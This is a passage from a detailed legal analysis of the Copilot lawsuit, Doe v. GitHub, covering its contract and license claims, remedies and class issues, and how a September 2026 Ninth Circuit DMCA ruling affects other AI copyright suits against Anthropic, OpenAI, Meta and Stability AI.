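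*Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 Federal Circuit decision, had facts much like those alleged here. Robert Jacobsen ran an open-source project for controlling model trains, and a competitor copied files from it but left out the authors' names and copyright notices. The court held that the attribution terms limited the permission to copy, so the competitor could be liable for infringement. It also recognized that authors who give code away get something of economic value in return, such as a better reputation. That reasoning helps the programmers show that they made a bargain. But Jacobsen won the appeal on copyright, and the trial judge later dismissed his contract claim as preempted.

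*Artifex v. Hancom* (2017) is a better precedent for the programmers. Artifex offers Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, under the GPL or, for a fee, under a commercial license. Hancom, a South Korean software company, built Ghostscript into its products without paying or publishing their source code. A federal judge in San Francisco let the contract claim proceed, reasoning that Hancom had used Ghostscript without the commercial license and had publicly said it was using the program under the GPL.

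GitHub and OpenAI have not said that they accepted the licenses. They have said that training on public code is fair use, which would mean they had no need to accept a license. The programmers therefore have to show acceptance through the defendants' conduct. In the second amended complaint, the Joseph Saveri Law Firm alleges that the defendants accepted the licenses when they used the code to create Copilot, and accept them again each time Copilot outputs it. The defendants can hardly deny knowing about the licenses, since GitHub offers them to its users.

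Version 3 of the GPL treats anyone who modifies or "propagates" a program as having accepted the license. But it defines both as acts that need permission under copyright law, and it expressly acknowledges fair use. If what the defendants did was fair use, they did not accept the GPL by doing it. A judge may therefore have to consider fair use to decide whether a contract exists. The MIT License has no acceptance clause, so Doe 1, whose example is under that license, can rely only on the general law on acceptance by conduct.

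GitHub can also deny that it accepted the licenses by pointing to its terms of service, under which every programmer who uploads code gives it some rights. If those rights cover what Copilot does, GitHub never needed the open-source license. Tigar set this argument aside in May 2023 because the license claim was about output. GitHub could revive it by arguing that the terms cover output as well. OpenAI can't easily use it, because the users granted those rights to GitHub.

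The complaint is inconsistent about whether the defendants had a license. In the license count, the programmers' lawyers wrote that their clients "granted Defendants a license" to copy the code and make derivative works from it. In the earlier DMCA count, they wrote that the defendants "were not licensed" to train on the code or put it into Copilot. Plaintiffs may plead inconsistent theories, and the conflict matters less now that the DMCA claim has ended. But the statement in the DMCA count describes an infringement rather than a breach of the license, because a defendant who never had a license can't have broken its terms.

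### Training, output and breach

Besides the missing names and notices, the lawyers allege that the defendants committed a breach by not providing or offering Copilot's own source code. This allegation has received less attention.

The claim about source code rests on copyleft licenses such as the GPL. It can't apply to code under the MIT License, which doesn't require anyone to share source code. Even under the GPL, the programmers must prove that Copilot is itself a work based on their code and that the defendants distributed it. Version 3 of the GPL lets a company make and run modified programs privately without conditions, and Copilot's model stays on Microsoft's computers while users receive suggestions over the internet. The GNU Affero General Public License, which Does 2 and 3 have also used, partly closes this gap by requiring anyone who modifies a program and lets people use it over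 a network to offer them the source code. The programmers would still have to persuade a court that a trained model is a modified version of one of the programs it learned from, which is much harder than arguing that a suggested function is a copy.

Training alone is therefore a weak basis for the license claim. The programmers' lawyers include whether the defendants broke the licenses by training Copilot among the questions common to the class, but they tie the attribution breaches to Copilot's output. Their colleague conceded at the 2023 hearing that training alone perhaps doesn't violate the attribution condition, so it will be hard for them to argue that it does.

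To prove that Copilot's output breached their licenses, the programmers must show that it contained a protected part of their code without the required notices. Unlike the DMCA claim, this claim doesn't require an identical copy or evidence that someone removed a notice, because the licenses require anyone who copies the code to include the notices. The statement that most hurt their DMCA claim, that Copilot's output is "even more often" a modification, doesn't weaken this one, because the licenses also cover modified code. If Copilot gives another user Ada Sample's whole `longestWord` function with one variable renamed, that output could breach the MIT License even though it doesn't violate Section 1202(b) under the Ninth Circuit's rule.

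Short outputs are harder for the programmers to rely on, because the MIT License requires notices only on "substantial portions" of the code. Their evidence is also thin, since the only examples come from their lawyers' tests.

In December 2022, a month after the lawsuit began, GitHub launched a version of Copilot for businesses and promised to defend customers against certain copyright claims, spending up to $500,000 or a year's fees, whichever was greater. GitHub excluded customers who had changed the suggested code or hadn't turned on all the filters, and later removed the provision. The programmers' lawyers at the Joseph Saveri Law Firm treat the promise as another sign that GitHub expected trouble, calling it an acknowledgment that Copilot disrupts the relationship between authors and users. But software companies often make such promises to win business, so it is better evidence that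 customers worried about being sued.

### Is OpenAI responsible for Copilot?

OpenAI argued that it could not have broken a license through Copilot's output because GitHub sells Copilot. The programmers answered that Copilot is a joint venture. In California, the parties to a joint venture must intend to become partners, share an interest in the business, have an understanding about sharing profits and losses, and have equal authority over running it.

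The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this answer in June 2024. It relied on allegations that Copilot needs Codex to function and that OpenAI had described building and launching Copilot "in partnership with GitHub." OpenAI objected that GitHub alone had added features such as the matching filter, which suggested the two companies did not have equal control. Judge Tigar thought this did not negate the other allegations.

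He was generous to the programmers, because a company can supply an essential part of a product without any say in how the seller runs it, as an engine maker does for an aircraft. On the sharing of profits and losses, he relied on a paragraph in which the programmers' lawyers list the sources of revenue from the alleged DMCA violations, such as subscription fees. They do not say there how GitHub and OpenAI divide that revenue, and they do not mention losses. The contracts between the two companies should settle the question once the programmers can see them. The programmers do not need to prove a joint venture for the claim based on Codex itself, which OpenAI released under its own name, but they have no example of Codex reproducing their own code.

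### Conditions, promises and preemption

OpenAI's most substantial objection was that the attribution terms are conditions rather than covenants, so the programmers should have sued for copyright infringement. Suppose Ada tells a company, "You may copy this function only if you keep my name on it." She has set a condition, and if the company drops her name, it has no permission to copy and may be infringing her copyright. If she instead says, "You may copy this function, and you promise to keep my name on it," the term is a covenant, and dropping her name breaks a promise.

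Tigar thought that OpenAI was "likely correct" about the terms, but let the claim proceed. He quoted a treatise in which William Patry writes that courts commonly let an owner choose whether to sue for infringement or breach of contract when a licensee breaks a condition. Tigar concluded that an infringement suit "is simply one option a plaintiff may elect."

His conclusion has support, but most of the other authorities he cited show only that breaking a condition can lead to an infringement suit, not why it would also be a breach of contract. Under general contract law, failing to meet a condition is a breach only if the person also had a duty to meet it. The programmers would have a stronger case if they could show that the licenses both limit the permission and oblige the user to keep the notices. This isn't easy to show for the MIT License, which introduces its attribution clause with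 the words "subject to the following conditions."

The same distinction affects preemption. Tigar has held that copyright law displaces the programmers' claims for interference, unjust enrichment and negligence, but he hasn't decided whether it displaces the contract claims, and the defendants can still ask him to. If attribution is only a condition, the programmers are complaining that the defendants copied code without permission, which copyright law covers.

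The programmers can answer by citing the defendants' own argument on appeal that American copyright law contains no general right to credit. If so, a promise to give credit provides something copyright law doesn't, and a claim to enforce that promise isn't equivalent to a copyright claim. Also, unlike copyright, which binds everyone, a contract binds only the people who agree to it. The programmers seem to have the better argument, as long as they can prove that the defendants made a promise.

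The case law is divided, and the decisions in favor of open-source authors were about a different duty:

- In *Artifex*, the judge found that Hancom's duty to publish source code was something extra that copyright law does not impose.
- In *Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio*, a nonprofit that had bought Vizio televisions sued for the source code of the GPL software in them. Vizio moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. In 2022 a federal judge sent it back to state court for the same reason as in *Artifex*.
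- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit ruled against a lyrics website that accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius had an agreement that forbade commercial copying, and the court held that this promise added nothing to copyright.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge of Tigar's court dismissed contract claims over the copying of public posts from X. He objected that X was trying to control material that belonged to its users, through what amounted to a private copyright system.

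The programmers allege that they own their code, whereas the last two plaintiffs did not own what the defendants had copied. This difference weakens the comparison with X, but not with the general reasoning in *Genius*. *Artifex* and *Vizio* would be most useful for the allegation about Copilot's source code, which is the programmers' weakest on the facts. The closest decision on attribution is still the dismissal of Jacobsen's contract claim, a loss for the author.

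### GitHub's terms on selling code

The selling claim depends on GitHub's terms of service. When GitHub launched Copilot, users gave it the right under these terms to store, display and parse their content, make incidental copies, and analyze the content on its servers, as far as necessary to provide and improve its service. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm relies on the next part of the same section, under which the license "does not grant GitHub the right to sell Your Content."

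The programmers have a simple case. GitHub told its users that it had no right to sell what they uploaded. It then charged $10 a month for a product that was made from their code and sometimes gives subscribers pieces of it. The section that restricts GitHub from selling users' content also permits it to analyze that content on its servers, but this permission would not lead an ordinary user to expect such a product. If Copilot outputs Ada's `longestWord` for a paying customer, GitHub has given that customer her content in exchange for money.

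GitHub can answer that subscribers pay for a tool, not for anyone's files. By its own estimate, about 99 percent of suggestions match no existing code. The terms define the service broadly enough to include new products, and analyzing code to build one is arguably a way of improving the service. On this view, Copilot doesn't sell Ada's function, just as a paid search engine doesn't sell the pages it quotes. The comparison fits training well but fits a long verbatim output less well, because a search engine shows where the text came from and usually sends the reader there.

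GitHub also has an argument from the wording, because the sentence literally describes only what the license leaves out, while the programmers treat it as a promise not to sell. GitHub may get the right to sell the code from another source, and for much of the code it does, because the MIT License lets anyone sell copies if they keep the notices. The programmers' lawyers seem to have noticed this, since they allege that GitHub sold the code "in violation of the Suggested Licenses." For MIT code, the selling claim therefore depends largely on the license claim.

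The terms also deny GitHub the right to distribute or use content outside its provision of the service. The programmers might have done better with this restriction, because it does not require proof of a sale, but their complaint quotes only the part about selling.

The terms are less helpful to the programmers on attribution. Users keep a right to be credited, but they agree not to assert it against GitHub where doing so would prevent GitHub from reasonably using the rights they granted. GitHub could cite this waiver against the license claim too. The waiver helps GitHub only if Copilot's output is a reasonable exercise of the right to store, display and analyze code.

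The lawyers also quote GitHub's privacy statement, which does promise, "We do not sell your personal data." They argue that this covers source code because the statement defined personal data to include "documents, or other files." According to the complaint, GitHub changed the definition in May 2023 to mention code explicitly. This helps the programmers for the period after the change, but GitHub could argue it shows that the earlier definition did not cover code. It is also strange to call a function personal data when its author has published it for anyone to reuse.

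Finally, the lawyers allege that GitHub attracted open-source programmers and then released a product that competes with them, breaking the duty of good faith that California law implies in every contract. Courts use this duty to protect what the parties agreed to, and rarely to add new obligations. Unless the terms already restrict Copilot, this argument will probably fail.

### What could the programmers win?

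Contract damages are meant to put plaintiffs in the position they would have been in if the defendant had kept the agreement. If GitHub had followed the MIT License, Doe 1 would have received credit but no money. California law does not allow contract damages whose nature and origin are unclear, and the monetary value of missing credit is hard to determine.

In *Artifex*, the judge ruled that a jury could base damages on the price of Ghostscript's commercial license. An author who sells a paid version of their code could use the same method, but the lawyers do not allege that any of the five programmers sells one. An author could also try to prove that credit would have brought a job or a client. That would take evidence about who saw the code, and the programmers have not yet offered any. A plaintiff who proves a breach but no measurable loss may get nominal damages, a token sum such as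 one dollar. Only Does 1, 2 and 5 can seek damages.

The programmers would rather have a share of the profits from Copilot, but in June 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that they could not. California courts generally do not award a defendant's unjust enrichment when a valid contract defines the parties' rights. The programmers had not alleged that anyone obtained the contracts by fraud, mistake, coercion or request, or that the contracts were void. Alleging that they were void would have conflicted with both of the programmers' claims, which seek to enforce the contracts.

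The law was less clear than the result suggests. In *Foster Poultry Farms v. SunTrust Bank* (2010), the Ninth Circuit wrote that taking away improper profits "can be an appropriate remedy" for a breach of contract in California. That decision was not binding, and Tigar declined to follow it after reading the California case it relied on, *Ajaxo v. E\*Trade*, which involved a confidentiality agreement that expressly allowed additional remedies. He also found no California authority adopting a newer rule from the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law, that allows a plaintiff to recover profits from some deliberate breaches. His reasoning is careful, but the programmers can challenge it on appeal at the end of the case, and they have good reason to because the ruling prevents them from recovering most of the money.

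Tigar also rejected punitive damages, partly because the programmers' lawyers had not defended the request. California law generally doesn't allow such damages for breach of a commercial contract. The lawyers had also asked for the cost of enforcing the contracts, but American plaintiffs normally pay their own lawyers unless a statute or the contract provides otherwise. GitHub's terms of service are another obstacle to the selling claim because they exclude liability for lost profits and for indirect losses from the use or disclosure of a user's content.

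An injunction may therefore be the most valuable remedy left. Courts order a party to perform a contract when money would not be an adequate substitute, so it helps the programmers that credit is hard to price. They want an order requiring the defendants to follow every license on code that Copilot was trained on or reproduces. For code under the GPL, that might include publishing source code. A judge would more likely consider a narrower order, such as one that extends GitHub's code referencing to every suggestion with a long match. The lawyers allege that the defendants could have trained Copilot to supply the notices itself. In tests by Xu and colleagues, most models could not name the right license for code they had copied, which suggests that a separate search tool would work better.

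### Can thousands of programmers sue together?

The case is worth much more as a class action than as five individual claims, and Tigar hasn't yet considered whether to certify a class. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm proposes one class for an injunction and another for damages. Both use the same broad definition as the original complaints.

The class definition does not require that Copilot reproduced the person's code. That is a serious problem for the damages class, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion* that every class member must have standing in order to recover individual damages. To identify the members who have standing, someone would have to search Copilot's past suggestions, if GitHub still has them, and match them to authors. Common code appears in many repositories, so the search would often lead to people who had copied it from someone else.

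The court would then have to decide, for each programmer, whether the programmer or an employer owned the code, whether the copied part was creative and long enough for the license to apply, and which license was on the repository at the time. For a damages class, the common questions have to be more important than individual ones like these. It helps the programmers that the defendants' central conduct was the same toward everyone, but that conduct only shows that Copilot leaves out notices, not whose notices it leaves out.

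The five named plaintiffs also do not match the class fully, because they have used only six of the eleven licenses. The June 2024 order lists the same six as the licenses the defendants allegedly broke. None of the five is said to have used the 2-Clause BSD License, the Boost license, the Eclipse license, the Lesser GPL or the Mozilla license. A judge might accept them as representatives anyway, because the attribution clauses are similar. The allegation about source code is different, because it would benefit authors who chose copyleft but not those who used only the MIT License.

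The injunction class has better prospects. Its members don't need to prove individual losses, and one change to Copilot could benefit them all. The selling claim is also easier to handle for a nationwide group than the license claim, because GitHub's terms are governed by California law for everyone. The MIT License and the GPL don't specify which state's law applies, and the five plaintiffs live in New Hampshire, Illinois, Idaho, South Carolina and Massachusetts. However, GitHub has revised its terms several times since 2015, so the members may not all have agreed to the same wording.

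### Will the case stay in federal court?

Federal courts can hear ordinary contract disputes only when a federal statute gives them jurisdiction. The programmers pleaded only one basis for bringing this case in federal court, their DMCA claim. Tigar heard the contract claims under supplemental jurisdiction, which covers state-law claims that are part of the same dispute as a federal one.

A federal judge who has dismissed every federal claim may keep the remaining state claims or dismiss them so that the plaintiff can refile in state court. He weighs efficiency, convenience, fairness to the parties and respect for the state courts. Tigar has handled the case since 2022 and has written three long orders on it, which favors keeping it. But discovery has barely begun, and a state judge could answer the open questions about California contract law with more authority. If Tigar dismissed the claims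 on these grounds, the programmers would still have time to refile, because federal law pauses the filing deadline while the claims are pending and for thirty days after dismissal.

It could be a mistake for the programmers to delete the dismissed DMCA count from their complaint. In *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a federal court loses supplemental jurisdiction over state-law claims when the plaintiff amends the complaint to delete the federal claims. As long as the DMCA count stays in the complaint, Judge Tigar can choose whether to keep the state-law claims.

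The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 may give them a more secure basis for being in federal court. It lets federal courts hear a proposed class action under state law if there are at least 100 members, at least one member comes from a different state than a defendant, and more than $5 million is in dispute. The first two requirements look easy to meet. The third is uncertain because the programmers' losses are hard to measure, although the cost to GitHub of changing Copilot might count toward the total. The lawyers did not cite this statute in the second amended complaint, but courts usually let plaintiffs correct such an omission.

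### After the ruling of September 2026

Miller's opinion is dated September 16, 2026. The programmers had fourteen days, until September 30, to ask the panel or a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the appeal, unless the court gave them more time. News coverage of the ruling mentions no such request, but these requests often go unreported. If they made none, the Ninth Circuit would normally have issued its mandate on October 7, returning the case to Tigar. He could then end the pause he ordered in 2024 and set a schedule for discovery and class certification.

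The programmers can also ask the Supreme Court to review the DMCA ruling. They have ninety days, which end on December 15, 2026, and a justice can add up to sixty more. If they asked for a rehearing in time, the ninety days instead start when the Ninth Circuit refuses it. The justices take very few cases, and they are often reluctant to review a ruling while the lawsuit is still going on in the trial court. But the programmers can wait and ask the Supreme Court to review the 2026 ruling after a final judgment and further appeal on the contract claims.

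## What does the ruling change for other AI lawsuits about removed copyright notices?

In the western states, a plaintiff can no longer win under Section 1202(b) just by showing that an AI tool's answer lacks the author's name or copyright notice. The ruling is much less helpful to a company that deleted such information from files before training a model on them. Several other suits accuse AI companies of doing that, and the programmers' loss hasn't ended those suits.

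### Who has to follow the ruling

The Ninth Circuit marked Miller's opinion "For Publication," which makes it binding precedent. Later three-judge panels of the Ninth Circuit must now follow it, and so must federal trial judges in Alaska, Arizona, California, Hawaii, Idaho, Montana, Nevada, Oregon, Washington, Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands. A larger group of Ninth Circuit judges, the Supreme Court or Congress could still change the rule, but trial judges must apply it until then, even if the losing side has asked for a rehearing.

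Judges elsewhere may adopt Miller's reasoning if it persuades them, but they don't have to. This matters for OpenAI because most of the copyright suits against it are in New York. In April 2025, a judicial panel that groups similar federal cases sent several authors' suits there from California, including *Tremblay*. A judge who receives a case this way normally applies their own circuit's reading of federal law, so OpenAI can't rely on its victory in *Doe v. GitHub* to bind the court in those suits.

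Music publishers filed *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* in Tennessee in October 2023, and a judge there transferred it to California the following year. If the case had stayed in Tennessee, the *Doe v. GitHub* ruling would have been persuasive but not binding.

The panel decided what "remove or alter" means, and its reading binds judges in the Ninth Circuit on every claim under Section 1202(b)(1), including claims about training. But the panel treated the programmers' own training argument as forfeited, so a trial judge in California can still decide either way whether stripping notices from training files violates the section.

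| Suit | Court | Where the CMI allegedly went missing | Effect of the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concord v. Anthropic* | Northern California | Before training and in Claude's answers | Badly weakens the output part, leaves the training part open |
| *BMG v. Anthropic* | Northern California | Before training and in Claude's answers | The same |
| *Andersen v. Stability AI* | Northern California | Mainly in generated images | Changes the legal test, but not in the artists' favor |
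| *The Intercept v. OpenAI* | New York | Before training | Not binding |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Northern California | Before training | Little, because Meta had already won this claim on another ground |

### *Concord v. Anthropic*

The publishers' first suit against Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, covers the lyrics of 499 songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*. BakerHostetler's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* says the publishers allege that Anthropic copied lyrics to train Claude and that Claude gives out lyrics without their CMI. Unlike the programmers, the publishers also sued for copyright infringement.

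In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, Judge Eumi Lee dismissed the publishers' CMI claim in March 2025 with leave to amend (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The publishers amended the claim, and she let it proceed that October. Anthropic had argued that the publishers had not shown it knew that removing CMI would help conceal infringement. According to Dickstein and Perry (2025), Lee pointed to the allegation that Anthropic had deliberately chosen an algorithm called Newspaper, which removed more CMI from the training data than other available methods. The publishers alleged that Anthropic did this to keep Claude from producing CMI when users asked for copyrighted material.

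This is the kind of allegation that the programmers lacked. It names a program, places the removal before training, and gives a motive.

Newspaper is a free tool that takes a web page and returns its main text without the menus, advertisements and footers. If a page contained song lyrics with "© 2019 Sample Music" at the bottom, the tool would return the lyrics without that notice. The downloaded page was a copy of an existing work and carried the notice, so leaving the notice out fits Miller's reading of "remove" far better than a model predicting code does.

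Anthropic could still try to use Miller's wording. An extraction tool usually leaves the downloaded page unchanged and writes the selected text to a new file, so Anthropic could argue that the new file never contained the notice. A judge would probably reject that argument, as they would if it came from a programmer who copied everything in a file except the header.

By September 2026 the music publishers' case against Anthropic had reached summary judgment, so the publishers needed evidence. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had argued in April that the publishers had not shown any removal of CMI. On September 17, the day after the Ninth Circuit ruled, Anthropic filed a "statement of recent decision," a short notice used to tell a judge about a new ruling (docket entry 805, according to PayAuthors). Anthropic wrote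 that the opinion bore on both sides' DMCA arguments and offered to file a short supplemental brief.

The opinion is a serious problem for the publishers' claim about Claude's answers. The publishers would now need evidence of more than a model producing lyrics without a credit, such as a separate program that deletes credits from finished answers.

For the training claim, Lee has to use Miller's definition but must still decide whether the evidence meets it. The publishers need to prove that Anthropic ran Newspaper on pages containing their lyrics and that those pages carried CMI. They also have to address the innocent explanation that Anthropic chose the most thorough tool only to get cleaner text. Internal messages about why Anthropic chose Newspaper could matter more than anything in the Ninth Circuit's opinion.

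At a daylong hearing on October 21, 2026, Lee appeared open to the argument that training on lyrics is fair use and asked how to "slice and dice" the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She sounded less receptive at a later hearing, where she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported. As of early December 2026, there was no report of a decision on the motions.

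### The newer suits against Anthropic

In *BMG v. Anthropic*, another music publisher's suit before Lee, Anthropic moved on October 13 to dismiss the whole CMI claim. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026), Anthropic relied on *Doe v. GitHub* against the claim about outputs. It argued separately that BMG had not plausibly alleged that CMI was removed from its compositions during training, or the two states of mind that Section 1202(b) requires. Anthropic would hardly have needed the separate argument if the Ninth Circuit had settled the question of training. Lee has scheduled a hearing for February 24, 2027.

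BMG alleges that Anthropic removed CMI from works it had obtained by torrenting, a file-sharing method often used for pirated copies. It also alleges that Anthropic used datasets from third parties. If someone else had removed the notices before Anthropic received a dataset, BMG would have to rely on paragraph (3), which requires distribution, and training a model on a file is not obviously distribution.

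The music publishers' second suit against Anthropic concerns 20,517 works. In August 2026 Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the CMI claim and the part of the infringement claim based on Claude's outputs. According to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026), Anthropic objected that the complaint gave no example of an output reproducing any of the works. Anthropic didn't seek to dismiss the torrenting claim against the company, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sought to dismiss the direct torrenting claim against him.

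In early November, a judge dismissed claims against both Anthropic and Amodei with leave to amend (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). There isn't enough evidence to credit *Doe v. GitHub* for the dismissal, because Anthropic filed its motion six weeks before the Ninth Circuit ruled and so already had other grounds.

Examples of output are also getting harder to find. Anthropic agreed in the first *Concord* suit to maintain guardrails against reproducing lyrics, and the court approved the agreement in January 2025. BMG's six examples all came from a 2023 declaration by the *Concord* publishers' investigator. The Ninth Circuit has thus weakened the legal basis for the output theory when plaintiffs were already struggling to support it with recent facts.

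Plaintiffs have kept bringing claims about training. In October 2026, Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog* reported a suit alleging that Anthropic pirated songs from the internet, removed their copyright management information (CMI) and trained Claude on them.

### *Andersen v. Stability AI*

Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued the makers of several AI image generators in January 2023. Their lawyers, Butterick and the Saveri firm, also represent the programmers. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick dismissed the artists' DMCA claims with prejudice, applying the same identicality requirement as Tigar.

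Tigar then certified his own order for appeal, which gave the artists a reason to keep their dismissed DMCA claims. Their second amended complaint includes those claims but drops the unjust enrichment and breach of contract claims that Orrick had dismissed. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen plaintiffs file 2d amended complaint*, the artists wanted to preserve the DMCA claims in case the Ninth Circuit brought about "a material change in law."

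The change in the law doesn't help the artists much. Orrick had compared the generated pictures with the artists' originals, and a lack of identical copies no longer defeats a claim by itself. But under Miller's rule, even an identical picture would not support a claim without facts showing removal of the copyright notice.

The artists would struggle to supply those facts from the output. An image generator like Stability AI's Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a picture that fits the user's prompt. It doesn't open an artist's file during this process, so it has no signature to remove. The artists also said in their first complaint that an output was unlikely to closely match any particular training image.

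The artists might do better with a claim about how the developers prepared the images. Developers often crop pictures to a fixed shape before training, which can cut off a signature in the corner. That resembles *Murphy*, in which someone cropped the printed credit out of a photograph. But the artists would have to persuade Orrick to reopen a claim he had dismissed with prejudice, and show that a developer who cropped millions of pictures to fit a model had reason to know that the cropping would help or hide infringement. They don't have to do either for their separate copyright infringement claims, which Orrick allowed to proceed.

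### What courts have required for claims about training

The Intercept's claim against OpenAI concerns how the company prepared its training data. The news site alleged that OpenAI used Newspaper and a similar tool, Dragnet, to extract the text of its articles without their authors, titles and copyright notices. There was unusually good public evidence for this, because OpenAI had stated in its 2019 paper on GPT-2 that it used both tools to build that model's training data. The Intercept also alleged that OpenAI had reason to know that people would be less likely to pass on ChatGPT's answers if they saw whose work was in them.

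Judge Rakoff let the removal claim against OpenAI proceed, but dismissed the claim that OpenAI had distributed articles without CMI and all the claims against Microsoft. The Intercept had to describe plausibly how the CMI was removed and how the removal was linked to infringement, and it could not just assume that OpenAI had distributed the stripped files. Rakoff sits in New York, so he doesn't have to follow Miller's reading of "remove." If he followed it, the removal claim would probably survive, since the tools work on copies of articles that carry the notices.

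In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors accused Meta of deleting copyright information from pirated copies of their books before training its Llama models. In March 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California found their allegations sufficient. He thought it reasonable to infer that Meta had removed the information to keep Llama from repeating it and revealing that it had been trained on copyrighted books. Lee accepted much the same inference about Claude seven months later.

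The authors still lost this claim in June 2025. Chhabria had just ruled that Meta's training was fair use on the evidence before him. Since fair use is not infringement, he concluded that removing CMI could not have concealed any infringement through training. His reasoning did not depend on what "remove" means.

The authors would still have lost under *Doe v. GitHub*. Deleting a copyright page from a downloaded book clearly counts as removal under Miller's rule, but they would have failed to prove the link to infringement. The claim in *Concord* could fail for the same reason if Lee finds that training on lyrics was fair use.

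The publishers could then argue that removing the notices helped or hid an infringement other than training. If Claude gives a user a full set of lyrics, that output may infringe copyright even if the training did not. Plaintiffs who allege torrenting could argue that a company deleted the notices to hide where it got the files. Chhabria's reasoning covers only infringement through training, so it doesn't rule out either argument. But each plaintiff would have to connect the deletion to the infringement, and deleting a notice from a file that stays inside the company does little to hide an earlier download.

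In August 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action accusing Meta of removing copyright management information (CMI) from art used in AI training, Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reported. The judge gave the plaintiff, a Los Angeles 3D artist, a chance to fix the complaint.

### Infringement and fair use

The programmers had not sued for copyright infringement, so the Ninth Circuit didn't have to decide whether Copilot's output copies protected expression, or whether GitHub and OpenAI needed permission to train on the code. A company could therefore defeat a Section 1202(b) claim over an output and still have to pay for infringing copyright with the same output.

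The panel did not rule on fair use either, though CCIA's joint brief with the Chamber of Progress argued that this kind of training is fair use. CCIA writes that the court adopted the brief's position, which is right about CMI but not about fair use.

According to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), two California judges found in June 2025 that AI companies' training was fair use, though one warned that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled that ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of Westlaw's case summaries when it trained a rival legal search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so it is still unsettled whether training generative AI is fair use.

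Chhabria gave the warning in *Kadrey*, where he ruled for Meta largely because the authors had presented too little evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) predicts that later cases will depend on such evidence, including evidence of "dilution," the theory that large numbers of AI-generated works could reduce sales of human ones. Law360's *IP Notebook* describes this theory as unsettled. The *Kadrey* authors have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, pointing to divergent rulings, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

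The parties in *Concord* disagree about the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. Anthropic argues that lyrics were a tiny part of the web text it used to train a general-purpose model. It also quotes Universal Music, which told investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue." The publishers answer that if Anthropic did not particularly need their lyrics, it had no good reason to copy them, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).

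If an appeals court held that training a generative model on copyrighted works is not fair use, that would also help plaintiffs who bring Section 1202(b) claims over training. They could point to the training as the infringement that removing the notices helped to hide, which the *Kadrey* plaintiffs could not do.
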